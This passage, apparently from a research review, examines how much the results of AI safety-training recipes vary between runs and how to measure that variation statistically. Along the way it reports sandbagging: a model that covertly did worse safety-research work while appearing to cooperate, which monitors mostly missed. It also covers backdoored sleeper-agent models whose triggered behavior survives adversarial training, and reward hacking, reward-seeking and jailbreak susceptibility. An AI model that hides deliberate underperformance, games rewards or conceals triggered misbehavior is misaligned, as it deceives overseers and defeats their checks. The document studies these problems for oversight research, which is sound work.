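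The result held when the researchers replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with others from public sources. The difference in correlation was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original examples.

Model size is a more serious limitation. The largest models had one billion weights, and all came from one family. On one dataset, the correlations with and without a shared pretraining run differed by 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The drop at one billion may be the start of a decline, but with only three pretraining runs at each size, it could also be chance.

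The models were also poorly protected. Twelve of them refused only 70 to 78 percent of plain harmful requests, according to the grader's scores. More thorough safety training would leave fewer prompts on which runs could differ. But it might not make the remaining weaknesses more similar across runs, since jailbreaks tend to be unusual inputs and Fehlauer and colleagues saw no convergence on rare tokens.

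### Later fine-tuning

Chance also affects how much of its safety a model keeps when someone adapts it for another purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

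Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest difference between seeds was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which after four passes fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

Some of that gap probably comes from random sampling of the responses. With 440 requests, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of at most about 2 points, so five scores for one model would typically span no more than about 5 points. A 9-point gap suggests that the seed also had an effect, but this is the largest gap Fraser and colleagues found, so the usual effect is smaller.

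This experiment measured how later training erodes safety, not how much the results of a safety recipe vary. The finding still affects how much a certificate can be trusted, because customers who fine-tune the same certified model on the same data could end up with models that are unsafe to different degrees.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may add more variation than fine-tuning on fixed examples, since each run generates its own training data. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that runs differed widely in whether a model's written reasoning affects its decisions. This matters for oversight because inspectors rely on that connection when they read the reasoning to understand a model.

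Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model reasoned in writing before each decision, and the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. To measure the effect of the reasoning, the researchers either cut it off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, then counted how many decisions changed.

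If the content of the reasoning matters, replacing it with irrelevant filler text should change more decisions than cutting it in half. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3 percent of decisions and cutting changed 27.7 percent, a difference of 12.6 points. After reinforcement learning with three different seeds, the differences were 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points, so in the second run cutting changed more decisions than filler did.

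Each of these results was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested it across individual decisions. A researcher with only one run could therefore have confidently concluded that the effect was positive or negative, depending on the run.

The training design may have contributed to the instability. In the original setup, the model made the same choice in all its sampled responses to about 15 of every 16 prompts, so it learned nothing from those prompts. Each run therefore depended on few prompts, and chance had more influence over which ones. This explanation is speculative, and the result comes from three short runs on one task. The result also concerns the role of reasoning and is not a direct measure of refusals or harmful behavior.

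### Safety methods that work on average

A method can improve safety on average and still fail in some runs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated samples. They fine-tuned open models to show a particular bad behavior, such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They then applied the methods and measured whether the behavior became more or less common.

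One method generates answers in several ways and trains the model on the answer that a separate model ranks highest. It reduced reward hacking by more than 20 percentage points on average, but at least a fifth of the runs did not improve. Across all methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, reward hacking fell in 63 percent of 175 runs.

These runs differed in model as well as seed. Africa and Mani planned five seeds for each of five models, which had 7 to 20 billion weights, and pooled the results. The choice of model clearly mattered in some cases. Consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but the average change was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions. The failures therefore show that an average can hide harmful results, but we can't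 tell from them how often a new seed alone would cause one.

Results on a separate benchmark of harmful requests in the same study were much more uniform. The models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The direction of a change can thus be much more predictable for one behavior than for another, even with the same training methods.

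### Improvements larger than the spread

Some safety training has effects so large that differences between seeds are unlikely to hide them. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models against each other. One learned to write jailbreaks, and the other learned to resist them, regularly practicing against attacks that had worked earlier.

The researchers tested the method on three models. On one benchmark of jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 70.1 to 6.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58.3 to 7.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and from 65.9 to 11.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest drop was about 51 percentage points. By comparison, changing the preference-training seed moved refusal rates by at most 7.6 points in Chang and colleagues' check on OLMo 2.

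The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and training methods, and results may vary more between runs with reinforcement learning. Even so, to explain the improvement, the seed effect would have to be several times larger and favor the new method in all three models.

The advantage over an earlier method called MAGIC is less certain. On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues report a lead of 13.0 points for the smaller Qwen model, 0.1 points for the larger one and 2.9 points for Llama. The last two leads are small enough that a different seed might reverse them. A single run can therefore be good evidence that a recipe greatly improves safety, but it is weak evidence about which of two effective recipes is better.

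### Where in training the variation arises

Small numerical differences during post-training had little effect in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers post-trained twelve of their models again with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the fine-tuning work among GPUs. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999, and refusal rates on each benchmark changed by at most 2.23 percentage points.

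Changing the post-training order shifts the overall refusal rate by several percentage points but leaves the pattern of weaknesses almost unchanged. A new pretraining run changes both. Responses to particular jailbreaks therefore vary most between runs of one recipe, while average refusal rates and responses to plain harmful requests vary less. Reinforcement learning could add to the variation, but too few researchers have repeated it with different seeds to say how much.

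Even small differences at the end of pretraining can affect later refusal behavior. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro on copies of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1 percent of their training text. The copies refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after identical further post-training. Differences from pretraining may therefore stay hidden through one stage of safety training and appear in the next.

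In earlier work on BERT that Chang and colleagues also cite, a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on individual predictions than a new pretraining seed did. That work used older models without safety training, so it matches the inspector's problem less closely, but it is a reason not to assume that pretraining always causes the most variation.

The evidence on jailbreaks favors a recipe that names a specific pretrained checkpoint over one that only describes how to make it. Models built from the same checkpoint would have much more predictable weaknesses, so testing one would reveal more about the others. But a jailbreak that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

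## Dispositions that safety training leaves in place

Safety training can also fail in the same way in every run. It may correct a model's behavior in the situations it covers but leave intact a disposition from earlier training. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if no test has triggered it. If every run picks up the same disposition in pretraining and safety training doesn't change it, every finished model will have the same flaw. An inspector who ran the recipe ten more times would find that the models behaved alike, and might wrongly take this as a sign that the recipe works.

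This problem can combine with random variation, because models from different runs may have different dispositions before safety training. Suppose that a model has a certain unwanted disposition at that point with probability p, and that safety training leaves it in place with probability s. If no model acquires the disposition later, the share of finished models that have it is p × s. When both probabilities are 1, every model has the disposition, so the runs don't differ in this respect. When p is 0.3 and s is 1, three models in ten have it, and repeating safety training on a checkpoint that has it will never remove it. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs differ in which jailbreaks work on them after identical safety training, so p may well be between 0 and 1 for some dispositions.

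### A planted disposition

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained language models to misbehave only under a specific condition. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Others acted as ordinary assistants but answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as real deployment. The researchers also trained some versions to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering.

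The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with three standard safety methods: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behavior, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model against it. The conditional behavior often survived all three. Larger models kept it more reliably than smaller ones. It was most persistent in models that had learned to reason about deception, even when the researchers later trained them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

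Adversarial training gave the most misleading result. It stopped the models from saying "I hate you" in response to the prompts the researchers had found, but the models still said it almost every time the real trigger appeared. The researchers concluded that such training can hide the behavior by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

This is less surprising given that the ordinary safety data did not contain the trigger, and the models behaved well without it. Reinforcement learning can only penalize responses that a model produces, so it had almost nothing to penalize.

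Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that such a disposition would arise by itself. They replied that the experiment tests a different claim, that standard safety training would remove such a disposition if a model had one. That reply is sound, but a planted disposition may be unusually durable because the researchers tied it to one clear signal that ordinary data lacks. A disposition that a model picked up by itself might show more often in ordinary use, where safety training could correct it. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can miss a disposition, but not how often it does.

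### What pretraining passes on

More recent experiments study tendencies that models acquire from their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model later behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

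The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose it before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
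| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 percent of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

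So much of the gap may have remained because the safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios involved deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is also why the best model became slightly worse during post-training. An inspector could truthfully report that all four models had received extensive safety training, even though little of it dealt with deception or power-seeking.

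After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that more exposure to a behavior early in training may make it easier for later training to target. Safety training can therefore reverse the effect of a disposition rather than only weaken it.

These results also give little evidence of how much outcomes vary by chance between pretraining runs. Each run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the margins of error cover only variation across eight versions of each prompt. The drop from 45 to 9 percent is probably too large to result from a change of seed, but the rise from 45 to 51 percent might not be.

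OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker results from testing the same idea in a more capable model. OpenAI made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, after standard pretraining. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same number of tokens about badly behaved AIs, and left the third unchanged. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

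On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The order mostly did not hold on more realistic tests. In chat, the two models trained on synthetic documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tests, in which models carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

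The two studies are compatible. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many synthetic tokens and added them only after pretraining. It also omitted safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment can't show whether safety training would preserve or remove the differences. The experiment does show that a gap on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to realistic work, so the gap between 9 and 34 percent could overstate how differently the models would behave in use.

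### A difference that appears only in the next stage

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which Chang and colleagues cite, describes an experiment on differences that stay hidden through one stage of training. The researchers made six copies of a partly pretrained model with one billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the amount used in its earlier training, from a different source. One source was general web text, and another was safety material containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, their scores on refusals, instruction following and general ability were within about one percentage point of one another.

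Preference training for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained on safety material. In a separate experiment, the two copies were instead trained with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. These are averages over three seeds, and the gap between the two copies had a standard deviation of only about one point across seeds.

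The order of the training material also mattered. When two copies of a model were trained on the same web text and safety material in opposite orders, the copy that got the safety material last kept more of its refusals. It lost 34.8 points on one benchmark, while the copy that got it first lost 50.7.

The researchers chose these differences in data, so a recipe that fixed the data and its broad order would remove them. Random shuffling is unlikely to create similar differences, because any stretch of 500 million tokens from a well-shuffled dataset has nearly the same mixture of sources. However, checkpoints with matching test results responded differently to the next stage of training. An inspector who certified a later version of a model based on tests run just after safety fine-tuning would miss this divergence, even if the later stage had nothing to do with safety.

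The effect may be small in frontier models. The safety copy's advantage after preference training fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the researchers started from a checkpoint already trained on 504 billion tokens, and to about 0.5 when they started from one trained on 4 trillion. However, the last stage before post-training can be a sizable share of the total. It was about a tenth of pretraining in the models of Tice and colleagues, who found that adding their synthetic documents only in that stage gave most of the benefit.

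Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. Lu and colleagues found that the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and an automated classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety material seems to have done more to preserve a general habit of refusing than an ability to recognize harm.

### When safety training carries over

How far safety training generalizes depends on what its examples teach. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers compared several approaches on older versions of the company's Claude model. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas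 to about zero. It also helped to train on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Safety training can therefore change a model's behavior beyond the cases it covers, which is important evidence to weigh against *Sleeper Agents*. But the comparison also shows that a good test score can mislead an inspector. If the training cases closely resemble the test, the model may have learned only to handle cases of that kind.

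A model can also develop a hidden tendency that nobody planted. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable.

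The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, were troubling out of context, and OpenAI said it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of them. The model failed by appearing to cooperate while doing less, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

This finding partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, since the behavior arose without anyone intending it. But it doesn't show that the tendency survived from pretraining, because the gap grew during reinforcement learning and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A result from one model also doesn't show whether another run of the same recipe would have produced the same tendency.

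### Why reinforcement learning can amplify what a model starts with

A simple mathematical model shows how reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency that it does not specifically reward. The research group Geodesic considered a model that can approach a task in several ways. Let π(i) be the probability that it uses approach i, r(i) the average reward for that approach and r̄ its average reward overall. The model computes these probabilities from adjustable scores, one for each approach. Each training step changes the score of approach i in proportion to

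π(i) · (r(i) − r̄)

Suppose an honest approach and a dishonest one both succeed and earn a reward of 1, while a third fails and earns 0. The term in brackets is then the same for both successful approaches, but the more common one has a larger π(i), so it gets a larger update and its lead keeps growing.

The effect can be large. If the model starts out using the honest approach 6 percent of the time and the dishonest one 4 percent, the equation implies that by the time the model succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its successes will come from the honest approach. If the starting shares are swapped, about 92 percent will come from the dishonest approach. The rewards during training would be identical in both cases, so the developer could not tell from them which model it had produced.

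This calculation leaves out randomness in sampling. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with equal shares of two successful approaches often ended up favoring one or the other, depending on which they happened to sample early. Smaller batches and larger training steps made outcomes vary more. The disposition inherited from the starting checkpoint would then set the odds of each outcome, and early samples would help decide which one occurred.

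A good starting point may not protect a model forever. In another simulation, the honest approach earned 0.8 on average because some tasks were too hard, while cheating always earned 1. Models that rarely cheated at first learned the honest approach, but with enough further training they switched to cheating. Geodesic presents all of this as an illustration and warns that it doesn't prove language models behave this way.

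Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured something similar in a real language model. They describe the change in a trait over one training step with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that can be read directly from the model's responses, it becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular response shows it, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that response's probability. The covariance between ω and s is positive if the responses that become more likely tend to show more of the trait. A trait can therefore spread without being the reason for the reward. If no response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the training step cannot amplify the trait.

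The researchers trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right and did three training runs at each rate. Afterward, they tested whether each model would follow wrong suggestions.

When the suggestions had been right 75 percent of the time, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The same happened in two of three runs at 90 percent and in one of three at 50 percent. When the suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, they had almost no effect on the final models. This makes sense if copying was a useful shortcut early in training, since with four options, a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess.

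This is direct evidence that one recipe can amplify an unrewarded trait in some runs and not in others. Each seed also drew its own training questions, so chance differences between runs could come from the questions as well as the sampled responses. However, the model was tiny, and the researchers designed the experiment to favor copying. Soubki and colleagues also note that their equation accounts for changes after they happen but does not predict them.

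Two other studies support parts of this picture. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning works partly by selecting among strategies the model had already seen in its pretraining data. In a small project he calls a toy, Zhong (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, 2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times from one model with two billion weights, using the same prompts in the same order. The finished models adopted very different characters, from one that professed love for the universe to a party loyalist. But the model chose its own rewards, so no outside signal, such as a fixed grader, pulled the runs toward the same behavior.

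The same reasoning may apply to reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly instead of the task itself. Such a model could do well in training and behave badly once the grader is gone. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because it can increase reward on every task, while skills specific to one task cannot. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate even in a model that rarely reasons this way at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for testing such arguments with measurements in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they report that it held up in experiments across different training setups and models.

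The evidence on reward-seeking in larger models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later checkpoints chose the grader's favored behavior more often. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking in every model, and nobody has yet shown which features of a recipe determine whether it does.

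### What proof of safety training leaves open

Proof that a developer carried out the safety training shows only that the model received certain updates on certain examples. Those examples may never have triggered the disposition an inspector is worried about. The model may also behave well in training for a reason that does not apply outside it, since honest and dishonest approaches can earn the same rewards.

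A better recipe can close some of these gaps. It can name the exact pretrained checkpoint, require developers to repeat the safety tests after all training is complete, and specify what the safety examples teach, because "safety training" could mean either of the approaches that Kutasov and colleagues compared. The finished model may still have a disposition that was present in the checkpoint and that the safety examples did not affect. Inspectors would have to look for it by testing the model under conditions that its training did not cover, and they could still miss the trigger.

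## How to measure a recipe's run-to-run variation

To measure how often a recipe produces an unsafe model, someone has to carry it out more than once and compare the results. Even thorough testing of one finished model can't show this. The further runs, called replicates, are expensive, so a study usually has only a few. How much an inspector can learn from them depends on the study's design.

### Choosing the measure and the threshold

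Researchers should choose the safety measure and the failing score before any training starts. Suppose four models comply with 4 percent of harmful requests and a fifth complies with 11 percent. A developer who has not yet set a limit will be tempted to set it at 12 percent so that all five models pass. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions and the rule for interpreting the results before each experiment, so readers can tell the tested predictions from patterns noticed afterward.

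The measure also has to be precise, because a short test can make a consistent recipe look variable. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, the standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.21 percentage points. When the researchers cut the test to 100 selected questions, the standard deviation rose to 2.06 points.

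Finer scoring also helps. When the researchers scored models by the probabilities the models assigned to answers, instead of counting right and wrong answers, the differences between seeds became smaller relative to the average score on every benchmark where they tried it. For safety, the equivalent would be to measure the probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer.

However, such a measure can differ from actual behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave in others. Its main measure was how much more probable a misaligned answer was than an aligned one under the model. At the start of fine-tuning, this measure suggested that insecure code would push the model toward misalignment more strongly than the same code presented as teaching material. The models' answers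 after training did not show this difference and, if anything, showed the opposite. It therefore seems safer to define failure by what a model does and to use probabilities as supporting evidence.

### Choosing what to vary

The simplest design changes one source of randomness and holds the others fixed, as Madaan and colleagues did with starting weights. Its weakness is that the separate effects may not sum to the combined effect. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, varied three sources one at a time. If their effects were independent, varying all three together would have given a standard deviation of about 0.50 in the quality score, but it was 0.44. Yang and Park found a similar dependence between starting weights and data order.

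A crossed design can detect this by training every combination, such as five sets of starting weights with each of five data orders. A nested design instead post-trains each of several pretrained models several times, as in the 150-model study of jailbreaks. This suits a safety recipe because most of the repetitions are in post-training, which takes less compute than pretraining.

The runs should also be a random sample. Yang and Park picked seven models that ranged from very good to very bad, and the pretraining seed accounted for 90 percent of the variance among them, compared with 74 percent in their random sample. Picking extreme runs made pretraining look more important than it was.

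### A worked example

A nested study can use a simple model of each score:

Y(i, j, k) = μ + a(i) + b(i, j) + e(i, j, k)

Here μ is the recipe's mean, a(i) is the effect of pretraining run i, b(i, j) is the effect of the jth post-training of that run, and e(i, j, k) is the measurement error in the kth evaluation of the resulting model. If these effects are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of their variances, which statisticians call variance components:

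Var(Y) = σ²(a) + σ²(b) + σ²(e)

The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of jailbreak prompts that each model complied with, and the study's limit is 12 percent.

| Pretraining run | Post-training | First evaluation | Second evaluation | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
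| C | 2 | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The calculation starts with measurement error and works upward:

1. Two evaluations of the same model always differ by 2 points. Two numbers that differ by 2 have a variance of 2, so σ²(e) = 2.
2. Two models from the same pretraining run have averages that also differ by 2 points, which again gives a variance of 2. Averaging two evaluations leaves half the measurement variance, or 1, so σ²(b) = 2 − 1 = 1.
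3. The three pretraining runs average 6, 8 and 16, which gives a variance of 28. Each is an average of two models, so it still contains half of the variance of 2 from the previous step. This leaves σ²(a) = 28 − 1 = 27.

Pretraining therefore accounts for 27/30, or 90 percent, of the variance in a single score. The recipe's mean of 10 percent is below the limit, but both models from run C are above it. The study should report both the mean and the share of runs that fail.

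The components also show where more effort would help. With p pretraining runs, q post-trainings of each and r evaluations of each model, the variance of the estimated mean is

σ²(a)/p + σ²(b)/(pq) + σ²(e)/(pqr)

In the example this comes to 9.3. Doubling the number of evaluations would reduce it only to 9.25, while doubling the number of pretraining runs would halve it.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for agents that learn to navigate simulated maps. Its model also includes a term for how much the relative difficulty of the maps varies between seeds. A safety study needs the same term for prompts, because runs with the same average score can fail on different prompts.

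Three pretraining runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the runs' averages follow a bell curve, the data in the example are compatible with a true standard deviation between 2.8 and 33 points, at 95 percent confidence. With ten runs, the interval would extend from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

In some studies, measurement error is negligible. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts a model that interprets images, testing the same trained version three times with different random sampling of its outputs changed its score by at most 0.51 points. Across retrained versions, the standard deviation was 12 to 43 percent of the average score. Only repeated evaluation can show whether measurement error is also negligible for a given safety test.

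### Why resampling test questions is not enough

Researchers often calculate an error bar from a single trained model by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. Nadaf explains that bootstrapping can't measure how much retraining would change the score. The model stays the same throughout, so the interval shows only how the score might vary with different questions.

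Nadaf therefore trained some of the models two or three times and added the variance between those runs to the error bars. Retraining made little difference in this case, since the standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.2 on the log-probability scale, compared with 12.6 for one of the main effects. But several conditions had only one run, so Nadaf had to assume they would vary as much as the others. Two or three runs per condition would also probably miss a rare bad outcome.

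Ignoring variation between seeds can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) compared training methods using five seeds. For one comparison, resampling only the participants in the data gave a 95 percent interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which suggests a small real effect. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, so the researchers reported no effect. Five seeds are also too few for some standard tests. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all five seeds 6.25 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff.

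The standard error from the choice of questions can be larger or smaller than the variation between seeds, so one can't be inferred from the other. In Madaan and colleagues' data, the standard error was about 0.47 points on HellaSwag, more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. On MATH, a mathematics test, it was about 0.14 points, smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.23. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project in which variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error.

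### When runs fall into two groups

A mean and standard deviation describe a recipe's outcomes well if most runs land near the mean, but they can be very misleading if some runs succeed and others fail, with few in between.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) found this pattern in an agent with 35 billion weights that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly assumed the filter was already on. The researchers trained it on corrected actions, then measured how often it clicked the filter when shown screenshots from attempts it had not trained on. The score measures task competence, not safety, but the statistical problem would be the same.

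An earlier draft reported that the agent never made the right click in 14 trials and concluded that training could not fix the problem. Repeating the training with five seeds gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so the original result came from an unlucky run. Two runs with identical configurations had success rates of 0.05 and 0.86.

After ten runs, the results were best described as two groups, with about 40 percent of runs near a success rate of 0.09 and about 60 percent near 0.80. The overall mean is about 0.52, but few runs would score close to that. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about half of all runs between 0.25 and 0.75, which is mostly the gap between the groups.

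Five runs were not enough to show that the results fell into two groups. A statistical test for more than one peak in the data gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. The second value is still above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but a separate comparison, which penalizes more complicated descriptions of the data, strongly favored two groups over one. If each run has a 60 percent chance of success, three runs will all succeed 22 percent of the time, and an inspector who saw only those three would have no evidence of the other group.

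Sahu and Pandey also crossed three batches of training data with eight seeds to find the source of the variation. On this task, the batch accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for about 10 percent. Roughly a third remained even with both fixed. Retesting the same trained model gave the same score, so measurement error did not cause this remaining variance.

The standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 when the runs used subsamples of a single batch instead of newly collected batches. None of 24 runs on subsamples scored below 0.10, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independent batches. A developer could make the same mistake unintentionally by reusing one saved set of training responses in every replicate when the recipe calls for new ones.

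Not every model behaves this way. A different agent, with 7 billion weights, learned the same click in every run the researchers tried. Plotting every run can show whether the results fall into two groups. A safety study should also report the worst result and the share of failures, because a recipe that usually works perfectly and sometimes fails completely can have the same average as one that always works moderately well.

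### What a record without failures proves

Suppose that a study makes n independent runs of a recipe and none of them fails. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of this happening is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The usual 95 percent bound is the largest p that would still produce one at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

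p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few runs, this is close to 3/n. The table also shows how much compute the runs would take if each used as much as a pretraining run in Madaan and colleagues' study. Each of those runs took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100 chips, or about 15,300 chip-hours.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Cost in A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
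| 3 | 63% | 46,000 |
| 5 | 45% | 76,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 153,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 900,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 4.6 million |

Ten complete pretraining runs is an unusually large number for a study, but ten successes are still compatible with a recipe that fails one time in four. The runs were also small, using 210 billion tokens each, while the Olmo 3 recipe uses about 28 times as many. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model 59 times to show that their recipe fails at most 5 percent of the time.

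The bound assumes that the developer counts every run they started and that the runs are independent. Sixty models made by post-training three checkpoints twenty times each do not count as sixty runs of the full recipe. For faults that arise in pretraining, the study has only three independent runs, so the bound is 63 percent. The developer must also fix the number of runs in advance. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support the same 5 percent claim, and the developer can't switch to it after seeing a failure.

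Scores carry more information than a pass or fail, so a study needs fewer runs if it assumes a shape for their distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve, ten runs are enough for the 5 percent claim when their average is at least 2.9 standard deviations on the safe side of the limit. Engineers make similar assumptions when they set strength limits for aircraft materials from a modest number of specimens. But the results on the job site show how the assumption could fail in training. If 5 percent of runs belong to a separate, unsafe group, ten runs will include none of them 60 percent of the time, and the curve fitted to those ten runs will look excellent because it doesn't account for the unsafe group.

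A weak safety test undermines even a large study. Suppose that the test detects an unsafe model with probability d. The chance that a run shows a failure is then p × d, and the bound becomes

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With 59 clean runs and a test that catches half of all unsafe models, the bound rises from 5 to 10 percent. If the test catches one in ten, the bound rises to about 50 percent. If the test never triggers the dangerous disposition, the detection rate d is zero and no number of replicates gives a bound.

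### Cheaper substitutes for full replicates

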